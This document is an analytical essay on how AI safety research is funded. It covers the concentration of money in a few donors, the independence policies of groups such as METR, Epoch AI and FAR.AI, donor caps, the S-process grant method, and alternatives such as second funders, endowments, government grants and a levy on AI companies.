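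Both groups said Musk had not funded them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind the group.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a competitor was secretly paying its critics, since a court might want to know. But who paid a group's staff had no bearing on whether its arguments about OpenAI's restructuring were right. Funding matters more when readers can't check a claim themselves. For example, a reader who can't judge an analysis of an AI model's behaviour may reasonably trust it less if it comes from a group that a rival company supports.

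Suspicions about a group's funding are also easier to raise than to dispel. A small group may need lawyers to respond to a subpoena, and it can't easily prove that it has no secret donor. Publishing a full donor list would help, but some donors want privacy, and if the money traces back to one household, opponents can criticize the group for that instead. Transformer quoted a forum user who warned that critics could portray groups funded with AI money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". OpenAI could make a similar argument about any critic that relies on Coefficient, however independent the critic's work is.

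### How strong the evidence is

Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Habryka knows the funders well but lost money through their decisions, Elmore runs a group that Coefficient turned down, and the funders are defending themselves. Their accounts show that donor influence is plausible and that grantees worry about it, but not how often it changes what a group publishes.

Agreement between donors and grantees is weak evidence of donor pressure, because donors may choose grantees who already share their views. Suppose 100 people want to start AI safety groups and half of them share the main donor's view of the risk. The donor funds 36 of the 50 who agree and 4 of the 50 who don't, because it thinks the others have worse ideas. Of the 40 funded groups, 90 percent agree with the donor, although nobody has changed their mind or hidden an opinion.

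In that example, each group is independent, but the field is much less diverse than the people who wanted to join it. Choosing evaluators from within the field can have the same effect. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were among the evaluators the Survival and Flourishing Fund named for its 2025 round, which also recommended money for MIRI. Even if they had no part in that recommendation, the fund was asking people from the field it supports to judge that field's ideas.

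Changes over time would provide better evidence. If groups softened their criticism after winning a large grant, or became more outspoken after losing one, shared beliefs would be a less convincing explanation. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had dropped a project or rewritten a report because of a donor.

Medicine has much better data on a related question, whether industry-sponsored studies report more favourable findings. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) draws on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found a benefit, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely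 to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show a difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. The gap may come from earlier choices, such as which rival treatment to test against, or from decisions about what to publish. This part of the review applies best to AI safety, where donors also influence which questions researchers ask.

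The numbers from drug research don't transfer to AI safety. A drug company earns money when a trial of its product succeeds, but Moskovitz earns nothing if one of Redwood's control methods works. The closest match in AI is a company that pays someone to test its own model. The direction of any donor bias is also uncertain, since a donor who fears AI might prefer alarming results, while one who owns AI shares might prefer reassuring ones. AI safety also has few studies of the same question with different funders. The drug comparison has a shared-belief problem too, since companies may choose to test the treatments they have most reason to think will work.

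### Whether large private giving is legitimate

Donors help decide which problems a field works on, even if they never influence its findings. In a debate in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps fund, Rob Reich and Alexander Berger disagreed about how much public justification this influence needs. Reich knows Coefficient well because he sat on GiveWell's board when Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, separated from it.

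Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as using private assets to gain public influence. He thinks it deserves scrutiny, like any other power in a democracy, rather than automatic gratitude. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try it in the United States. Reich also has ideas about education while exercising, but he can't pilot them in the country's schools. He thinks the danger grows when donors try to change public policy, which many AI safety groups hope to do.

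Before he led Coefficient, Berger worked at GiveWell, helping people decide where to give hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, and he sees a billionaire's giving as broadly the same activity on a larger scale. He finds Reich's demand for public justification almost "imperial". He also argues that democracies overlook people who can't vote in them. Someone who would benefit from a malaria vaccine has no American senator to call, and people who would move to a city if it built more homes have no say in its elections.

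Reich concedes that his theory does not easily apply to global problems, because there is no world democracy to approve a donor's plans. He still regards humanitarian giving as a second-best remedy for problems better handled through politics. He also denies that a personal vision of the good entitles a donor to tax subsidies and limited accountability.

Berger makes a good case that somebody should act for people governments neglect, but that doesn't mean the richest donors should choose which of those people's problems matter most or who speaks for them. Reich proposes that philanthropists test ideas and then ask the public to adopt them. That works fairly well for AI policy, because a legislature can reject a proposal that a donor paid to develop. It works less well for research, because no legislature votes on whether AI control deserves more money than some rival approach.

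For research, the main check on a large donor is other donors who think differently. Yet Reich recommends giving through organizations like Coefficient. He says wealthy donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three without help. If many of the new AI donors took his advice, their arrival might not increase the number of people deciding where the money goes.

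## Arrangements meant to protect independence

A group that depends on a few donors can refuse certain gifts, limit how much it takes from one source, or seek money from funds where several people decide on grants. These arrangements must address three dangers, and protecting against one often makes another worse. A donor may steer the work, the group may have a financial tie to a company it examines, or its funding may suddenly stop.

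### Refusing money from AI companies

The published policies differ most on gifts from AI companies' employees.

| Organization | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses | Refuses for now |
| Astralis Foundation | Refuses | Refuses |
| FAR.AI | Accepts up to 10% of its revenue | No published rule |
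| Epoch AI | Accepts for contracted work | No rule on its funding page |
| Center for AI Safety and MIRI | Not covered here | No published rule as of March 2026 |

METR has tightened its rules on donations from people at AI companies. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated fundraising post, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". By November, it could not accept any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

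The stricter rule limits how much METR can raise. Anthropic's match can quadruple a longer-serving employee's gift of shares, but none of that money can go to METR. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, because METR competes with AI companies for researchers.

The rule still allows some financial ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic but doesn't work there, so METR can still take his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. An AI company employee could have given to one of these funds without choosing METR as the recipient.

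AI companies give METR free access to their models, including what METR calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that companies charge for). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. A company that disliked a report could still end the free access, and although METR could still pay its staff, they would have less to study.

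The Tarbell Center, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI, refuses money from frontier AI companies and, for now, from their employees. But its publication Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which Transformer also covers. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders don't choose its stories or review them before publication. Reporters can't cover a company that employs their spouse, and staff can't own shares in individual companies they write about. Staff don't have to disclose friendships, which is a significant gap in a field where many funders, researchers and company employees know each other.

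These rules make it harder for a funder to influence a particular story, but the funder can still decline to renew its grant. Tarbell refused company money, but Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* still drew attention to its funding from Coefficient and other nonprofits. Tarbell's fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge.

### Accepting company money with limits

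Epoch AI works for the companies whose progress it measures. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In one, Epoch and OpenAI built FrontierMath, a mathematics test used on OpenAI's own models. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Epoch weighs this alongside five other questions and does not ban projects that lack such independence.

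Epoch doesn't publish the value of these contracts, so readers can't compare them with its donations. The larger donations it lists total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96 percent. This dependence on a single donor could affect Epoch's independence, as could OpenAI's influence.

FAR.AI allows revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, but its *We are committed to transparency* caps this revenue at 10 percent of the organization's annual total. With $9 million from other sources, FAR.AI could earn up to $1 million from developers. If its main donor left and income from other sources fell to $900,000, the cap would allow only $100,000 from developers. FAR.AI would then have to refuse anything above that when it most needed income, or abandon the cap.

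A group that caps its revenue can still face limits on what it publishes. FAR.AI sometimes signs confidentiality agreements and often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models. But it won't sign anything that limits its comments on publicly available models, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may delay publication until a company fixes a dangerous flaw, but not to protect the company from competition.

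### Cleaning up the money before it reaches a group

A fund can apply restrictions on behalf of all its grantees, as the Astralis Foundation does through its main pooled fund, Shared Horizons. According to Manifund, its ban also covers political parties active in AI policy. METR is one of the groups Astralis supports.

Pooling also protects against the loss of a donor. If 15 donors each put $4 million into a $60 million pool and one left, the pool would shrink by about 7 percent. But Astralis decides where all the money goes and doesn't take unsolicited applications. If its staff overlook a group, that group gets nothing from any of the 15 donors, even if some of them might have liked its work.

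Coefficient Giving funds AI policy work and also invests in AI companies to advance its charitable goals, which creates a conflict of interest. In October 2026, it announced that it would immediately donate any equity from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would then gain financially from backing a policy that helped one of those companies. Manifund reports that the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

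The policy works less well if the shares replace money that Coefficient Giving would have given to the malaria charity anyway. If Coefficient planned to give $200 million in cash and the donated shares turned out to be worth $50 million, it could cut its cash gift to $150 million and have $50 million more to spend elsewhere, just as if it had kept and sold the shares. The risk is realistic because Coefficient already supports the charity heavily, including with a $212 million grant, funded by Good Ventures, that it announced in August 2026. Coefficient could rule this out by committing in advance to a level of cash giving, whatever the shares are worth.

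The policy also covers only equity from these investments. It doesn't apply to the Anthropic stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into a separate nonprofit, or to any Meta shares they still hold, which would also expose them to AI.

### Capping one donor's share

Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Coefficient points out that this can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give about one more dollar.

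The arithmetic is simple. If c is the largest share a group will take from its main donor and X is the money it has from everyone else, the most that donor can give is

D = X·c/(1 − c).

At a cap of 50 percent, D equals X, so each outside dollar allows one more dollar of D. The effect is very sensitive to the cap.

| Cap on the main donor's share | Extra money each outside dollar makes room for |
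|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 75% | $3.00 |
| 90% | $9.00 |

A 50 percent cap limits the main donor to half of a group's budget. If the group needs $10 million and other donors give $2 million, the main donor can give only $2 million, which leaves the group $6 million short even if the main donor is willing to pay the rest. One more outside dollar then raises the budget by two dollars, because the main donor can match it. Once other donors have given $5 million, the group can reach its goal, and further outside gifts only replace the main donor's money.

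If no other donor appears, X is zero and so is D, so a strict cap would close a group that its main donor wanted to fund in full. Epoch's published list includes about $2.2 million from other donors. With a 50 percent cap on donations, Epoch could have accepted only $2.2 million of Coefficient's $47.8 million, for a total of $4.4 million instead of $50 million.

Tarbell's matched fundraising started slowly on Every.org. Its page there, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, promised that a donor would match each dollar up to $200,000. A copy from December 2025 showed two supporters and $42,428 towards a goal of $400,000, though Tarbell may have raised more elsewhere.

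Caps should also apply to donors rather than funds. Moskovitz supplied 88 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendation for FAR.AI. If a group got $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from the fund, with the same share from Moskovitz, it would appear to meet a 50 percent cap even though 94 percent of the money came from his household.

A cap on any one donor's share of a group's funding mainly protects the group from losing all its money at once, and makes it easier to ignore a donor's wishes. It does not protect against financial ties to AI companies, and could strengthen them if the new donors were Anthropic employees.

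### How the S-process divides a donor's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process to combine several people's judgments. In 2026, twelve part-time recommenders worked across three tracks. The process has five main steps:

1. Groups apply, usually after winning a small, quick Speculation Grant, which guarantees that the recommenders will consider them.
2. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
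3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
4. The funders indicate how much money they want to allocate on each recommender's advice, and an algorithm works out the grants.
5. The funders review the results and decide what to pay.

The second step matters because an applicant may have an excellent use for its first $100,000 but a poor one for its third. In the simplified example below, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, score the value of the first, second and third $100,000 for three applicants.

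| | Control lab | Testing group | Policy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 5 | 7, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 1 | 9, 7, 5 |

The funder gives each recommender $300,000 to allocate, and the recommenders take turns. On each turn, an algorithm gives $100,000 to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, given all earlier allocations.

Ana allocates her first $100,000 to the control lab, which she scores at 10, and Ben allocates his to the policy group, which he scores at 9. On their second turns, each supports the same applicant again. Ana scores a third $100,000 for the lab at only 5, so she allocates her last $100,000 to the testing group, which she scores at 7. Ben allocates his last $100,000 to the policy group because he scores a third $100,000 there at 5 and a second $100,000 for the testing group at 4.

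The funder could instead average the two recommenders' scores, or trust Ana more than Ben. The results are very different.

| Method | Control lab | Testing group | Policy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben allocate $300,000 each | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| The funder averages their scores | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Ana allocates $500,000 and Ben $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
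| Ana allocates all $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

With equal budgets, the policy group gets the largest grant even though Ana thinks it is worthless. The method's main advantage for unusual projects is that they need one strong supporter instead of a consensus, but this is also a risk if Ben is badly wrong. Averaging favours projects that everyone moderately likes. In its 2026 results, the fund attributes $10.4 million, or 16 percent of the total, to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which appears from its name to be such an average.

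The S-process limits donors' influence over grants only as far as the donors allow. In the last two rows, when the funder moves money from Ben to Ana, the policy group goes from the largest grant to none, even though neither recommender has changed their mind. Funders can also override a result after the algorithm has run, and Tallinn's published priorities give applicants a strong idea of what he wants.

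The method does even less about the other two dangers. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both left, the twelve recommenders would have nothing to allocate. The method also doesn't lower a concentration index that counts donors, or end the donors' ties to AI companies.

### Lightcone Commons and regranting

Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's grant platform, is building a faster version of the S-process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round took months and had further delays and confusion in 2026. Lightcone Commons aims to run a round every month. Invited "direct grantors" can also make immediate grants on their own authority. The next round reimburses them from the first money it allocates to the same project.

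Its fifteen evaluators include the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some also judge applications for other funds. Nate Soares evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund. An applicant rejected by one fund may be judged by the same person at another, so the number of funds overstates the number of independent opinions.

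Lightcone Commons charges donors 5 percent on top of their grants, 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for the evaluators. Manifund reports that the platform expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. At the full rate, the evaluators would receive $900,000, or an average of $60,000 each, though discounts for large donors and a fee waiver will reduce that amount. Paying evaluators should make it easier to recruit people outside the usual circle. It also gives the evaluators a small financial interest in attracting more money, and therefore in keeping large donors happy.

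In regranting, a donor gives someone a budget, and that person can make grants without persuading a committee. Manifund's regrantors make their decisions publicly, and grants can arrive within days. Speculation Grants use a similar approach.

A regrantor can spot an unknown researcher quickly, but can also fund a friend's weak proposal. Lightcone Commons and the S-process compare more people's estimates, which makes a careless judgment easier to catch but takes longer.

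Scale also limits regranting. Manifund moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient provides more than 800 times that average per year. Regrantors can help a new group start without Coefficient's approval, but they can't replace Coefficient once the group has grown. Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the main funders of Lightcone Commons, so applicants there still rely largely on the same two donors.

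### A second large funder

If AI safety giving doubles, adding a second funder of Coefficient's size might do more for independence than doubling Coefficient's size. Groups rejected by one funder could apply to the other, and criticizing either would be less risky.

A funder might wrongly reject 30 percent of good projects and wrongly approve 10 percent of harmful ones. If a second funder independently made errors at the same rates, both would reject only 9 percent of the good projects, but at least one would approve 19 percent of the harmful ones. The increase in harmful approvals is an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people who can each act alone determines whether a risky thing happens.

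The trade-off depends on how bad the harmful projects are. Among nine good proposals and one harmful one, the second funder would rescue 1.89 good projects on average and add 0.09 harmful ones. Having the second funder would be worthwhile unless the harmful project did more than 21 times as much harm as a good one did good. That is possible in AI safety, where a project might publish a dangerous technique or provoke a political backlash. Funders can reduce the risk by comparing notes on proposals that worry them, but doing this too often would make their judgments less independent.

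A second funder would also reduce a group's risk of losing its whole budget at once. If two funders each pay half the budget and each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the group has a 9.5 percent chance of losing half its money and a 0.25 percent chance of losing all of it. With a single funder, it has a 5 percent chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but losing half the budget is usually easier to survive than losing all of it.

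The most serious objection to seeking a second large funder is that the obvious candidates are rich because of AI. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders could each match Coefficient, but both have a financial tie to a company that many safety groups examine. METR could not accept the founders' gifts. A crash could also shrink both fortunes at once, so the risks of losing each funder are linked. Such a funder would be much more useful to a group that trains researchers than to one that investigates Anthropic.

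### Endowments and reserves

An endowment would free a group from asking donors for money every few years. A group that spends 5 percent of its endowment each year needs an endowment 20 times its annual budget. Redwood would need a $700 million endowment to replace the $35 million a year it gets from Coefficient. That is 70 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe could happen within ten years has a strong reason not to lock up money in an endowment. In the first year, $665 million of the $700 million would fund no research. Spending it all over ten years would provide $70 million a year even without investment returns, enough for two groups of Redwood's size. An endowment also protects a group that has stopped doing useful work, because funders can't end its support by declining to renew a grant.

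A reserve that covers a few years of spending is much cheaper and still gives a group time to find new donors. CFG's *Our funding* explains that two foundations covered the European think tank's baseline costs for its first five years, while other donors pay for particular programmes. CFG can therefore lose a programme grant without closing. Redwood's reserves gave it similar protection in 2024, and the money left at the end of that year would have covered more than two further years at the same rate of spending. The same amount would last a group spending $35 million a year about ten weeks, so reserves have to grow with a group's budget.

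An organization's savings can also give it a financial stake in AI companies. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, a hedge much like Tallinn's. But Epoch could then profit from the success of AI companies, and its data can affect how investors see them. Transformer bans its staff from owning AI-related funds but lets them hold broad index funds. An endowment could follow the same rule and still have some exposure to AI, because those indexes include large AI companies.

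### Government grants

Public money can reduce a group's reliance on rich donors, and some groups already take it. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office and lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders. Epoch has also done paid work for public bodies. A group funded by several governments would be harder for any one of them to silence.

The strongest objection to government funding is that governments have their own interests in AI. They buy AI systems, compete with each other to develop them and write the rules that safety groups criticize. A ministry that wants its country to lead in AI may not renew a grant to researchers who recommend slowing down. Astralis refuses government money for its fund, which makes sense because it works on international cooperation and needs the trust of several countries.

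Government grants can also be short and narrow. AI Forge's awards, for example, last one year and are open to US universities. An independent nonprofit can't build a permanent team on a one-year grant, even if it finds a university partner. Contracts with agencies in several countries would spread the risk, but each would add its own rules and paperwork.

### A levy on AI companies

A government could charge AI companies a small fee and have an independent body distribute the money to safety groups. Companies would have to pay but couldn't choose who examined them. Unlike a law requiring paid audits, the fee could fund basic research that no company would commission.

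If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, a 0.1 percent levy on revenue would raise about $68 million a year from that company alone, and a 1.5 percent levy would raise about $1 billion, as much as Coefficient expects to commit this year.

A levy would protect against two of the dangers better than donations do. No company could withdraw its support after a critical report, and no individual donor could steer the work. But the groups' income would still depend on AI revenue. If they persuaded a government to stop the sale of a dangerous model, the levy would raise less and their budgets could shrink. The body could reduce this risk by saving in good years, or the government could charge a fixed amount instead of a percentage.

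Keeping the body independent is the harder problem. Much like Coefficient, it would be a very large funder run by a few people, but companies and politicians would have a strong interest in who those people were. A company that couldn't choose its critics directly could lobby for a board that would fund milder ones.

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, originally ran the industry's voluntary AI Safety Fund for the Frontier Model Forum. According to Manifund, the Forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. A levy would need a legally protected body that could outlast any one administrator, with fixed board terms and no right for companies to appoint board members. Splitting the money between two or three such bodies would cost more to administer, but a group turned down by one could apply to another.
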